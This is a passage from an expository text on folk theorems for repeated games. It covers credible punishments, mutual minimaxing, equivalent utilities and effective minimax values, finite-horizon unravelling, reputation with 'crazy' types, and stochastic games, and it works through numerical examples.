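| **δ = 0.9** | 3 | impossible | | | |

If nothing can make a player carry out the fourth punishment, nobody has to fear it, so the third punishment is not credible either, and neither are the first two. Fudenberg and Maskin state the result in terms of patience. For this target, the first punishment requires δ to be above 2/3. Each later punishment requires a higher bound, and the bounds converge to 1.

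### Minimaxing each other

The chain fails because the punisher suffers while the victim plays a best response. Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players is to make the victim take part in the punishment. After a deviation by either player, both play the action that minimaxes the other for a fixed number of rounds, n, and then return to the agreed path. If either deviates during the punishment, the n rounds start again.

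To see when this works, measure payoffs so that each player's minimax value is 0. Let v be a player's agreed average, b the highest payoff the player can get in any outcome of the stage game, and p the player's payoff when both minimax each other. Since the opponent is minimaxing, p cannot be above 0. At the start of the punishment the player can expect an average of

w = (1 − δⁿ)p + δⁿv.

The strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if two conditions hold for both players:

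v > (1 − δ)b + δw,

w > 0.

The first condition deters deviations from the agreed path. A deviator gets at most b in one round and then enters the punishment, which is worth w. The second condition makes the players willing to carry out the punishment. A player who deviates during it gets at most 0 in that round, because the opponent is minimaxing, and then the punishment restarts. Deviating therefore yields at most δw, which is less than w when w is positive. Later in the punishment, conforming is worth even more because fewer bad rounds remain.

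Both conditions cover only one deviation at a time, which is enough when players discount future payoffs. If a plan with many deviations were profitable, some plan with finitely many would be too, because very distant rounds hardly affect the total payoff. Either the last deviation in that finite plan is profitable by itself, or the player can drop it without loss and move to the one before. Repeating this step eventually leads to a single profitable deviation.

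In the example, p = −1, v = 0.5 and b = 1. With δ = 0.9 and n = 3,

w = −(1 − 0.729) + 0.729 × 0.5 = 1.5 × 0.729 − 1 ≈ 0.09.

This is positive, so the second condition holds. Deviating from the path yields at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.09, or about 0.18, which is less than 0.5, so the first condition holds too. Because the path uses a public coin, we should also check the case where deviating is most tempting, which is just after the coin selects D against D. Conforming then gives an expected payoff of −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35, compared with about 0.08 for deviating.

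The players' expectations during the punishment show why they put up with it:

| Rounds of punishment left | Average from conforming | Average from deviating |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| **2** | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| **1** | 0.35 | 0.08 |

In each of these rounds a player gets −1, although choosing C would guarantee at least 0. Players temporarily accept less than their minimax value because that is the quickest way back to the agreed path. The option of choosing C also limits how harsh the punishment can be. With four rounds, w would be 1.5 × 0.6561 − 1, or about −0.02, and a player would rather choose C for ever than take part.

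A single round of punishment would be enough here if δ is at least 2/3, which is also the lowest δ at which the permanent minimax threat supports this coin-tossing plan as a Nash equilibrium. The chain of ever longer punishments fails even at δ = 0.999.

The method works for any feasible payoffs that give both players more than their minimax values. Choose a whole number n greater than (b − v)/(v − p) for both players, and let δ approach 1. One round at b followed by n rounds at p is then worse than n + 1 rounds at v, so the first condition holds for δ close enough to 1. Meanwhile w approaches v, which is positive, so the second condition holds as well. This proves the folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibrium with two players who discount. (If the punishments are mixed, the proof assumes that players can see each other's mixtures, an assumption Fudenberg and Maskin later remove.)

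The two firms can use the same method to make the leader-and-follower agreement credible. After any deviation both produce 12 units for one round. The price falls to zero, and each loses the 36 that its output cost to make. They then return to profits of 18 and 9. The follower has less to look forward to, so its condition is the harder one to meet:

−36(1 − δ) + 9δ ≥ 0,

which requires δ to be at least 0.8. The leader has no reason to deviate at such a discount factor either. With this particular punishment, credible threats therefore require much more patience than the 1/9 that was enough for Nash equilibrium.

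The firms might still not carry out the punishment, since after a deviation each would save 36 if they agreed to skip it. Subgame perfection doesn't exclude this kind of threat, because it considers only what one player could gain by changing strategy alone.

### Punishments that ignore history

The chain of threats required the players to track who had failed to punish whom and how long each punishment should last. Under mutual minimaxing, every deviation instead starts the same n rounds of punishment. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that players who discount never need complicated punishments, at least in pure strategies. Any path of play that some subgame-perfect equilibrium produces can also be produced by a *simple* one. A simple strategy profile consists of that path and one punishment path for each player, so two players need only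 three paths. A player's punishment path starts from the beginning whenever that player deviates, whatever happened before.

The proof depends on each player having a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium under discounting. Osborne and Rubinstein explain that the set of equilibrium payoffs is closed and bounded, so it has a lowest point for every player. In any equilibrium, we can replace whatever would follow a deviation with the deviator's worst equilibrium. The deviator does no better than under the original threat, so still has no reason to deviate. The new threat is credible because it is an equilibrium. It also deters deviations from the punishment, so restarting the punishment is enough.

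So there is no need, as Abreu says, to "make the punishment fit the crime". A small deviation and a large one can have the same consequences. The result holds for every discount factor, not only for patient players, but it depends on players moving simultaneously within each round. *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2004) gives two examples of repeated games with sequential moves in each round, where the punishment has to depend on what the deviator did as well as on who deviated.

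Abreu's theorem does not specify how bad the worst equilibrium is. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) prove that if each player's worst equilibrium gives them exactly their minimax value, requiring threats to be credible does not change the equilibrium payoffs. We can replace the threats in any Nash equilibrium with equilibria that hold the deviator to their minimax value. No threat can be harsher, so the players still conform and the payoffs stay the same.

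The game with the self-harming punisher has such equilibria. Both players choose D for one round. A public signal then sends them to C against C for ever with probability (1 − δ)/δ, and otherwise they repeat the punishment. The average payoff from this is exactly 0:

−(1 − δ) + δ × [(1 − δ)/δ] × 1 = 0.

A player who deviates by choosing C gets 0 in that round and then restarts the punishment, which is also worth 0, so the player gains nothing. The probability is at most 1 when δ is at least 1/2. For these values of δ, every Nash equilibrium payoff in this game is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff, although a player who punishes alone loses 2 per round.

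## Credible punishment with three or more players

Mutual minimaxing works with two players because each has only one opponent to punish. With three players, each player's action has to help punish both of the others at once, and in some games no combination of actions minimaxes all three.

Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which three players each pick 1 or 2. If all three pick the same number, each gets 1; otherwise each gets 0. Two players can hold the third to 0 by picking different numbers, because the third cannot match both, so every minimax value is 0. But minimaxing all three players at once is impossible, because every pair would have to pick different numbers and there are only two numbers.

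No credible punishment can lower the payoff to 0, because every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this repeated game gives a payoff of at least 1/4 for any discount factor below 1.

### Why payoffs cannot fall below 1/4

In a single round, the players pick 1 with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. At least two of these lie on the same side of 1/2, say p₁ and p₂. If both are at least 1/2, player 3 can pick 1 and match the others with probability p₁p₂, which is at least 1/4. If both are at most 1/2, player 3 can pick 2 and match them with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is also at least 1/4. So whatever the players do, at least one of them has an action with an expected payoff of at least 1/4.

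Now let a be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium (strictly, the greatest lower bound). It is the same number for all three players, since they always get the same payoffs. Take an equilibrium that pays v. In its first round, some player can get at least 1/4 by choosing the right action. Whatever happens next is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so it pays that player at least a. The player must not gain by deviating, so

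v ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δa.

Some equilibria have v equal to a or as close to it as we like, so a itself satisfies

a ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δa,

which simplifies to a ≥ 1/4. The players can get exactly 1/4 by tossing fair coins in every round, which is an equilibrium of the stage game.

The punishers lose exactly what their target loses. They will carry out a punishment only if high enough later payoffs follow it, and the target receives the same payoffs.

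Nash equilibrium doesn't require threats to be credible, so it can support an average payoff of 0.1. A public signal tells all three players to pick 1 with probability 1/10, and otherwise tells players 1 and 2 to pick 1 and player 3 to pick 2. In the second case, player 3 could gain 1 immediately by picking 1 as well. The threat of permanent minimaxing deters this if 0.1δ ≥ 1 − δ, which means δ must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91. Players who don't discount can support 0.1 even with credible threats, by the theorem of Aumann and Shapley and of Rubinstein. Players who do discount can't support any payoff between 0 and 1/4 with credible threats, even at δ = 0.999999.

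### Rewarding the punishers

In the matching game, the feasible payoffs form a line segment from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), so nobody can reward one player without rewarding the others. Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem for three or more players excludes such games by requiring *full dimensionality*, which means that with n players, the set of feasible and strictly individually rational payoffs must have dimension n. For three players, the set must be a solid body, not a flat surface or a line. From a point inside the body, one can raise or lower any single player's payoff a little without changing the others' payoffs.

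Under this condition, patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs v that give everyone more than their minimax value. Measure payoffs so that each minimax value is 0. Choose a point v′ inside the body at which every player i gets less than in v but still more than 0. Then choose a bonus ε > 0 so small that, for each player j, it is feasible for j to get v′ⱼ while every other player i gets v′ᵢ + ε. The strategies have three phases:

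1. **Agreed path.** The players choose the actions that yield v.
2. **Punishment.** If player j deviates alone, the others minimax j for nⱼ rounds, and j best-responds.
3. **Reward.** From then on, j gets v′ⱼ in every round and every other player i gets v′ᵢ + ε.

If a player deviates alone during the punishment or the reward, the punishment phase starts again with that player as the target. Let b be the highest payoff player j can get in the stage game. The punishment has to be long enough that (nⱼ + 1)v′ⱼ > b.

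A player j who deviates from the agreed path gets at most b, then 0 for nⱼ rounds, then v′ⱼ forever. By conforming, j would get more than v′ⱼ on average over the first nⱼ + 1 rounds, and this total is worth more than b if j is patient. After those rounds, conforming gives j at least as much as deviating. The same calculation applies to deviations in the reward phase, where everyone gets at least their v′.

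A punished player cannot get more than 0 in any round of the punishment, so deviating only restarts it and postpones the better payoffs.

The punishers must also have a reason to punish. A player who refuses may avoid heavy losses for a limited number of rounds, but gives up the bonus in every later round. The lost bonus is worth roughly ε/(1 − δ) in total discounted payoff. As δ approaches 1, this grows without limit while the possible saving does not, so a patient enough player carries out the punishment however large those losses are.

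### A small fine in the matching game

A small change to the matching game illustrates the bonus. Suppose the odd one out loses 1/8 when exactly two players match. The feasible payoffs now fill a solid with corners at (1, 1, 1), (−1/8, 0, 0), (0, −1/8, 0) and (0, 0, −1/8). The minimax values are still 0, because a player who picks the number the other two are more likely to agree on expects at least 0. The players still cannot all be minimaxed at once.

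Suppose the players aim for an average payoff of 0.2 each, which is below the old limit of 1/4. They follow a public signal under which all three match with probability 0.232 and each player is the odd one out with probability 0.256. If someone deviates, the other two punish the deviator by picking different numbers for 13 rounds. The deviator matches one of them, so the other punisher pays the fine every round. In the reward phase, the signal makes everyone match with probability 0.2 and otherwise makes the deviator the odd one out. The punishers average 0.2 in this phase, and the deviator averages 0.2 − 0.8/8 = 0.1.

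With δ = 0.99, no player gains by deviating, even where it is most tempting:

| Player's situation | Average from conforming | Average from deviating |
|---|---|---|
| **Odd one out on the agreed path** | 0.197 | 0.097 |
| **Punisher who pays the fine, 13 rounds left** | 0.160 | 0.097 |
| **Target, 13 rounds left** | 0.088 | 0.087 |
| **Former target, odd one out in the reward phase** | 0.098 | 0.097 |

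Without the fine, the punishers could expect no more in the reward phase than the target does. If everyone averaged 0.1 in that phase, a punisher would average 0.088 from conforming and 0.097 from deviating, so it would deviate and the punishment would not be credible.

Any positive fine up to 1 gives the game full dimension, so very patient players can then sustain averages as close to 0 as they like. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore call the original game degenerate. That is fair as a statement about the limit, but almost identical interests cause almost the same difficulty at any given level of patience. If the fine is c, the players' averages never differ by more than c, and the earlier argument shows that no subgame-perfect equilibrium pays anyone less than

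(1 − c)/4 − c/(1 − δ).

With a fine of 0.0001 and δ = 0.99, this is still about 0.24.

### Two players with the same interests

Full dimensionality is sufficient for the folk theorem but not necessary. Suppose three players each name one of the other two. If two of them name each other, they get 1/2 each and the third gets 0. If no two do, everyone gets 1/3. The payoffs always add up to 1, so the feasible set is a flat triangle and full dimensionality fails. Punishment is still easy. Any two players can hold the third to the minimax value of 0 by naming each other, and they are willing to do so because 1/2 is the most either can get.

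On the other hand, two players with the same payoffs are enough to cause trouble. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1992), in *Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, discuss an example that Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna published in 1985. Player 1 chooses A, B or C, and players 2 and 3 each choose L or R. In each cell, the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is the payoff that players 2 and 3 both get:

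| Player 1's choice | 2 plays L, 3 plays L | 2 plays R, 3 plays L | 2 plays L, 3 plays R | 2 plays R, 3 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

All three minimax values are 0. But player 1 has to play C to help hold player 2 to 0, and B to help hold player 3 to 0. Suppose player 1 chooses A, B and C with probabilities r, s and t. Player 2 can play L, which yields 1 if player 3 plays R and an average of 3r + s if player 3 plays L. Player 3 can play R, which yields 1 if player 2 plays L and an average of 2r + t if player 2 plays R. The two averages add up to 5r + s + t = 1 + 4r, so at least one is 1/2 or more. So whatever player 1 does, one of the two players can get at least 1/2, and by the argument from the matching game, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them less than that.

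Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, prove that shared interests of this kind are the only obstacle. Two players i and j have *equivalent utilities* if there are constants c and d, with d > 0, such that

uᵢ(a) = c + d · uⱼ(a) for every combination of actions a.

The constants are there because changing the zero point or the unit of a player's payoffs does not change how that player behaves. If no two players have equivalent utilities, the folk theorem holds for a feasible set of any dimension.

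Their proof gives each player a separate punishment. For each player i, it uses feasible payoffs xⁱ to follow the minimaxing of i. Writing xⁱⱼ for what player j gets in xⁱ, these payoffs have to satisfy

- xⁱᵢ > 0, so that the target has something to look forward to,
- xⁱᵢ < vᵢ, so that the target would rather have kept to the agreement,
- xⁱᵢ < xʲᵢ for every other player j, so that each player would rather see someone else punished.

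In the game of naming partners, the agreement might be 1/3 each. Then x¹ could be (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), x² could be (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and x³ could be (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Fudenberg and Maskin's construction cannot even start here, because it requires a point v′ that is worse than v for all three players at once, and the total is fixed. (According to Abreu and colleagues, it has a small gap for the same reason even under full dimensionality. The agreed payoffs may lie on the lower edge of the feasible set, where no such v′ exists.)

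We can construct the payoffs xⁱ in general from pairs of feasible payoff combinations that two players rank in opposite ways. Such a pair exists for any two players without equivalent utilities, provided that neither is indifferent among all outcomes. We put the combinations from all these pairs in one list. For each player i, we then take a weighted average of the list, with the largest weight on i's least preferred entry, the next largest on the second worst, and so on, using the same set of weights for every player. The average formed for i is worse for i than the averages formed for the others. Mixing a little of player i's worst outcome, and even less of i's average, into v gives payoffs with all three properties.

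A punisher j who refuses to punish i becomes the target and ends up with xʲⱼ instead of xⁱⱼ for ever. That loss is the equivalent of Fudenberg and Maskin's bonus. The punishers only have to do better than they would in their own punishment, not better than under the original agreement.

### Why the condition is nearly necessary

Suppose two players have equivalent utilities, and rescale their payoffs to be identical. The same subgame-perfect equilibrium is then the worst for both, with some payoff a. In its first round, neither player can have an action that yields more than a, because that player would gain by taking it and still average at least a afterwards. The actions in that round must therefore hold both players to a or less at the same time.

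If the folk theorem held for this game, a would approach the pair's lowest payoff in the individually rational set as the players became more patient. Some combination of mixed strategies would then have to hold both of them to that payoff at once. In games where no two players can be held to their lowest individually rational payoffs at once, the absence of equivalent utilities is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for the folk theorem.

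In other games, the folk theorem can hold even when players have identical payoffs. It holds in all two-player games, including those where the players' interests coincide, because the two can minimax each other. Adding a fourth player to the original matching game also allows all the players to be minimaxed at once, because if two pick 1 and two pick 2, nobody can produce a match by switching alone. The four players can then use the two-player method from the previous section to sustain any average payoff above 0.

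### The effective minimax value

Wen (1994), in *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information*, drops the condition on utilities and changes the minimum payoff instead. Let N(i) be the group that contains player i and everyone whose utility is equivalent to i's, with payoffs rescaled so that the group's members always get the same. Player i's *effective minimax value* is

min over all players' mixed strategies s of [ max over members k of N(i) of ( max over k's actions aₖ of uᵢ(aₖ, s₋ₖ) ) ],

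where s₋ₖ stands for the strategies of everyone except k. The ordinary minimax value asks how much player i could get by best-responding. The effective version asks how much the group could get if whichever member is best placed to deviate does so.

In the three-player matching game, all the players belong to one group. Some player can always get at least 1/4, as shown above, and if all three toss fair coins, none can get more than 1/4. The effective minimax value is therefore 1/4. (If the players could not mix, it would be 1, because two of the three always pick the same number and the third can join them.) In Benoît and Krishna's example, the effective minimax value is 1/2 for players 2 and 3. Neither can get more than that when player 1 plays B and C with equal probability, player 2 plays R and player 3 plays L.

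Benoît and Krishna (1998) explain in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* that a player whose utility is equivalent to player i's won't harm player i too much, because they would harm themselves equally. Wen proved that no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives a player less than their effective minimax value, and that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than this value. In two-player games, and in games without equivalent utilities, this is the same set of payoffs as before.

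The effective minimax value is sensitive to details, though. A fine of one millionth lowers it from 1/4 to 0. It also depends on whether the players are equally patient and have the same information. Guéron, Lamadon and Thomas (2011), in *On the folk theorem with one-dimensional payoffs and different discount factors*, study games in which all players get the same payoff, either 0 or 1. If their discount factors are all different and close enough to 1, every payoff above the ordinary minimax values is possible again. Players who discount differently can disagree about which of two payoff streams is better, so the same future can reward one more than another. Something similar happens when players enter and leave the game at different dates. In *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (2023), the line of payoffs in the matching game becomes a three-dimensional set if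 the players discount over their lifetimes.

Sekiguchi (2022), in *A Folk Theorem for Infinitely Repeated Games with Equivalent Payoffs*, restores the lower payoffs by letting players choose whether to look at each other's actions. Looking does not lower a player's payoff, nobody can see who looks, and the players learn their payoffs only when the game ends. In the matching game, players 1 and 2 look, and player 3 always picks 1 without looking. On the agreed path, player 2 always picks 1, and player 1 switches between 1 and 2 as needed to produce the intended average payoff. If player 1 or 2 deviates, both pick 2 from then on.

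Everyone then gets 0 in every round, and neither player 1 nor player 2 can change this alone. The threat is credible because player 3, who could end the punishment by switching to 2 and would want to, doesn't know that it has begun. Sekiguchi proves that average payoffs arbitrarily close to 0 are possible this way, so the effective minimax value is not a lower bound when some players can choose to stay ignorant.

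### Punishers who have to mix

The proofs so far assume that everyone can see a punisher's mixture and not only the action it produces. Suppose instead that they see only the action, and that a punisher has to mix X and Y but gets a higher payoff from X in the current round. The punisher will choose X every time and say that it came up by chance. The target can then predict the punisher's action and may get more than the minimax value.

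Fudenberg and Maskin's solution is to adjust the rewards after the punishment, so that the punisher doesn't care which of the two actions to choose. Let g be the average gain from choosing X over Y in one round, and suppose that r rounds of punishment remain, counting the current one. If the punisher chooses X, the others reduce that player's payoff in every round of the reward phase by

(1 − δ)g/δʳ.

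The reward phase starts r rounds later and lasts forever, so a reduction of z per round is worth δʳz/(1 − δ) today, which this choice of z makes exactly equal to g. For example, if g = 1, δ = 0.99 and ten rounds remain, choosing X once lowers the punisher's payoff by about 0.011 in every round of the reward phase. Choosing X in all ten rounds lowers it by about 0.106. As δ approaches 1, these reductions shrink to 0 while the bonus ε stays the same, so if the players are patient enough, the bonus is always large enough to subtract the reductions from it.

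The players can detect any action that is not part of the mixture and punish it as usual. The punisher is indifferent between X and Y, and so is willing to mix them in the right proportions. The punisher has no reason to prefer those proportions to others, but that is true of almost every mixed-strategy equilibrium.

This adjustment changes a punisher's payoff without changing the target's, which is always possible under full dimensionality. Under the weaker condition of Abreu and colleagues, it may be impossible for a punisher whose interests are exactly opposed to the target's. That punisher needs no adjustment, because the punishment that is worst for the target is also best for the punisher, who is therefore already indifferent among the actions in the mixture. At most one punisher can be in this position, since two players whose interests are both opposed to the target's would have equivalent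 utilities, which the condition rules out. For the other punishers, Abreu and colleagues use a lottery instead of a reduction. Each punisher's actions determine the probability that play moves to an outcome that changes that punisher's payoff but not the target's.

With two players, Fudenberg and Maskin reward the punisher for choosing the action with the lower immediate payoff. The reward is a small probability that the mutual punishment stops and play switches to an equilibrium of the stage game.

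Punishers with equivalent utilities are harder to deal with, because the players cannot compensate one of them without compensating the other. Wen avoided this problem by assuming that everyone can see the players' mixed strategies, not just the resulting actions. *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi, 2007) removes this assumption by using a more general method to calculate which payoffs patient players can sustain.

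All these adjustments have to match the discount factor exactly. In the numerical example, the players set the reduction for δ = 0.99. If the punisher's discount factor is 0.98 instead, a reduction of 0.011 per round is worth about 0.45 today, less than the gain of 1, so the punisher always chooses X.

Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, ask which payoffs are possible if the same strategies must be an equilibrium for every high enough discount factor δ. They prove that a player can then mix only among actions that give the same payoff in the current round. The difference between the total payoffs from two such actions is a power series in δ. If this difference is 0 for a range of discount factors, it must be 0 everywhere, including at δ = 0, where only the current round counts.

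This rules out some of the harshest punishments and raises the lower limit on equilibrium payoffs. In their example, player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by mixing L and R equally, but R always gives player 2 a higher payoff than L. If player 2 chooses L with probability 3/4 and a third action, M, with probability 1/4, both actions give player 2 the same payoff and player 1 can get 3/4. The harshest punishment with a single action lets player 1 get 1. Player 1's limit is therefore 3/4 for strategies that have to work across a range of discount factors. Cavounidis and colleagues prove a folk theorem with such limits in place of the minimax values, provided that the set of payoffs above them has full dimension. Their theorem seems the safer guide for real relationships, where people rarely know exactly how much the others care about the future or how long the relationship will last.

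## Last rounds, changing states and imperfectly observed actions

The folk theorems so far assume that the game has no known last round, that the stage game never changes, and that everyone sees all past actions. A known last round can make threats useless, so that even very patient players get no more than their payoff in a stage-game equilibrium. When the game changes over time, hurting a player now may help that player later, so the minimax value has to take this into account. When players see only imperfect signals of each other's actions, the punishers may be able to push a player's payoff below the independent minimax value.

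### Unravelling from the last round

Suppose two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times, with the usual payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1. No round follows round 100, so both defect in it and get 1. A player who cooperates in round 99 can therefore expect 1 in the last round, but a player who defects in round 99 can also get at least 1 in the last round by defecting again. Nothing deters defection in round 99, so both players defect there too. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and every earlier round, so both players defect throughout, however patient they are.

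This backward unravelling rules out cooperation even in Nash equilibrium, where threats need not be credible. Mutual defection already holds both players to their minimax value, so neither can threaten the other with a lower payoff.

The two firms that choose quantities are in a different position, because their only stage-game equilibrium pays 16 each and their minimax value is 0. Suppose they meet for two rounds and don't discount. They agree to produce 3 units each in the first round and 4 in the second, but if one firm deviates in the first round, the other will produce 12 in the second. A firm that conforms earns 18 + 16 = 34, and a firm that deviates in the first round earns at most 20.25, so the agreement is a Nash equilibrium. It isn't subgame-perfect, because no firm would want to produce 12 units in the last round. If threats have to be credible, the firms produce 4 units each in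 both rounds.

### Games with several equilibria

A stage game with more than one equilibrium gives the players a credible threat even at the end. In this example each player has three actions:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **E** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

D against D is an equilibrium that gives each player 1, and E against E is an equilibrium that gives each player 3. C against C gives each player 4 but isn't an equilibrium, because a player who switches to D gets 5. If the game lasts two rounds, the players can choose C in the first round, then E if both chose C and D otherwise. Conforming gives a player 4 + 3 = 7, while deviating to D in the first round gives 5 + 1 = 6. The threat to play D is credible because D against D is an equilibrium of the last round. If players discount the second round by δ, conforming requires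 4 + 3δ ≥ 5 + δ, so δ must be at least 1/2.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose D with probability 3/4 and E with probability 1/4. Its expected payoff is 3/4, which in this game is also the minimax value, so it is the harshest threat available. Using it lowers the required discount factor to 4/9.

With more rounds, the players can choose C in every round but the last. Over T rounds they average 4 − 1/T, which is 3.9 for ten rounds and 3.99 for a hundred.

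Benoît and Krishna proved in 1985 that this idea works quite generally. If every player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game and full dimensionality holds, the players can get arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs above their minimax values, provided the game is long enough and they are patient enough. For most of the game they use the same punishments and rewards as in an infinitely repeated game. These take a fixed number of rounds, so they cannot deter a deviation when too few rounds remain. The players therefore end the game by rotating through each player's best stage-game equilibrium, and if someone deviates late, they switch to that player's worst one. In the example, an ending of ten rounds of E puts 20 units of payoff at stake. A longer game does not need a longer ending, so the ending hardly affects average payoffs when the game is long.

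In their later synthesis of folk theorems, Benoît and Krishna argue that whether a game ends matters less than whether its final part has several equilibria with sufficiently different payoffs. In one of their examples, cooperation unravels in a prisoner's dilemma even though the game is infinitely repeated. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets −3. With a constant discount factor δ, permanent cooperation requires δ to be at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 0) = 3/5. Suppose instead that the discount factor starts near 1 and falls towards 1/2, however slowly. Cooperation is impossible once the discount factor is close enough to 1/2, so it unravels back to the first round. If a lone defector gets only 4, the threshold is exactly 1/2. The discount factor then never falls below the threshold, and a slow enough decline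 allows every feasible payoff above the minimax values.

A finite-horizon folk theorem can hold even when some players get the same payoff in every equilibrium of the stage game. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) gives an example with three players. Players 1 and 2 get 2 in every stage-game equilibrium, while player 3 gets 2 in some and 3 in others. The threat of getting 2 instead of 3 in the final rounds can make player 3 choose R, an action against its short-term interest, for several rounds beforehand. While player 3 plays R, players 1 and 2 in effect play a different game, whose only equilibrium gives player 2 a payoff of 1 instead of 2. This creates a threat against player 2. The threats against players 2 and 3 can then make them hold player 1 to 0 instead of 2, so player 1 can be threatened too. Without discounting, player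 2 has more than one possible equilibrium payoff only if the game lasts at least 5 rounds, and player 1 only if it lasts at least 19.

Smith proves that the folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibrium holds in long finite games if such a chain reaches every player, with Wen's effective minimax values as the lower limits on payoffs. If no chain reaches everyone, the players left out get their single stage-game equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game. Their future payoffs are the same whatever they do, so they best-respond in each round.

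Smith also remarks that the condition is necessary for Nash equilibrium. The two firms are a counterexample, since they have only one stage-game equilibrium and still average 17 instead of 16 in the two-round agreement above. (Smith assumes finitely many actions, but the example works equally well if the firms can produce only 0, 3, 4 or 12 units.)

### A small chance of an irrational opponent

Fudenberg and Maskin note that, according to experiments and anecdotes, people often cooperate in long games with a known end. In the early 1980s David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson suggested that players may not be quite sure that their opponents are rational. Fudenberg and Maskin used this idea to prove a folk theorem.

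In their simplest version, each player is "crazy" with a small probability ε. In the prisoner's dilemma, a crazy player cooperates as long as everyone has cooperated and defects for ever after any defection. Suppose that nobody has defected yet and n rounds remain, counting the current one. A rational player who defects now gets at most 5 + (n − 1), since both players defect from then on. The player could instead cooperate until the other defects. This yields 3n if the other player is crazy, and at worst 0 + (n − 1) if not. Cooperating is therefore better if

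3εn + (1 − ε)(n − 1) > 5 + (n − 1),

which simplifies to n > (5 − ε)/(2ε). With a 1% chance that the opponent is crazy, both players cooperate whenever at least 250 rounds remain. In a game of 10,000 rounds, that covers the first 9,751.

The same method works for any feasible payoffs that give everyone more than some stage-game equilibrium does. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin extend it to all feasible payoffs above the minimax values. In this extension, the crazy players punish near the end of the game, when a rational player no longer would, and the fear of meeting one keeps the earlier mutual punishments credible. The proof relies on particular beliefs about a player who does something unexpected, and Fudenberg and Maskin warn that the theorem fails with some other beliefs.

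A finite game with a few irrational players therefore allows as many outcomes as an infinite one. The outcomes possible in a particular game depend on the kind of irrationality the players suspect, which the theorem lets the theorist choose.

Roy Radner had proposed a simpler explanation in 1980, that players ignore very small gains. If two prisoners cooperate until someone defects, either can gain at most 2 over the whole game, by defecting in the last round. Over 100 rounds, that is only 0.02 per round.

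### When the game itself changes

In a *stochastic game*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, a state such as the level of demand or the stock of fish in a lake can change from round to round. Each player sees the current state and then chooses an action. The state and the actions together determine the payoffs and the probability of each possible next state. A repeated game is a stochastic game with a single state.

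Punishers in a stochastic game can't simply minimize the target's payoff in each round. Suppose that the target's own actions make no difference, and that there are two states:

- In state A, the punisher can attack, which leaves the target with 0 but moves the game to state B. If the punisher holds back, the target gets 1 and the game stays in A.
- In state B, the target gets 3 and the game returns to A.

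The target's lowest payoff in a single round in A is 0. But a punisher who always attacks gives the target 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, which averages close to 1.5 if the players are patient. A punisher who always holds back gives the target 1 in every round. Compared with holding back, attacking lowers the target's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2 in the next round, so holding back is the harsher punishment whenever δ is above 1/2.

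The minimax value therefore has to cover the whole future. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, define it for each starting state as

min over the others' strategies [ max over own strategies of the average discounted payoff from that state ],

where a strategy is a complete plan for the game (strictly, the minimum and maximum are a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound). In the example, for δ above 1/2, the target's minimax value is 1 from A and 3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ from B. The two values converge as δ approaches 1.

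They need not converge if some change is irreversible. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-shot game can be treated as the first round of a stochastic game that then moves to a final state and stays there. Players cannot reward or punish one another in the final state, so no folk theorem can hold for stochastic games in general. A lake that has lost all its fish would be a less artificial example of a final state.

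Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved a general folk theorem for games in which players observe each other's actions. In Fudenberg and Yamamoto's account, it covers *irreducible* games. In these games, whatever any single player does, the others can give the state a positive chance of eventually moving from any value to any other. The feasible payoffs and the minimax values then approach limits that don't depend on the starting state, and patient players can sustain the feasible payoffs above those limits. Demand that fluctuates whatever the firms do satisfies this condition. (The example with states A and B doesn't, because the punisher can keep the game in A for ever. The minimax values converge anyway, so irreducibility isn't necessary for that.)

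Fudenberg and Yamamoto extend the theorem to players who see only public signals of each other's actions. In their proof, the players follow a plan that depends only on the current state until the state returns to where it started. The signals they saw along the way then determine each player's later payoffs. Irreducibility matters because a player who could prevent the return could also avoid the consequences of those signals.

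These theorems assume that the state changes many times within the period that patient players care about. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, instead shorten the rounds while holding the players' impatience per year and the speed of state changes fixed. The discount factor per round then approaches 1, but the current state still matters, since a firm with a strong position today may keep it for much of the future that the players care about. Pęski and Wiseman therefore redefine the feasible and individually rational payoffs for this case and prove a folk theorem for them.

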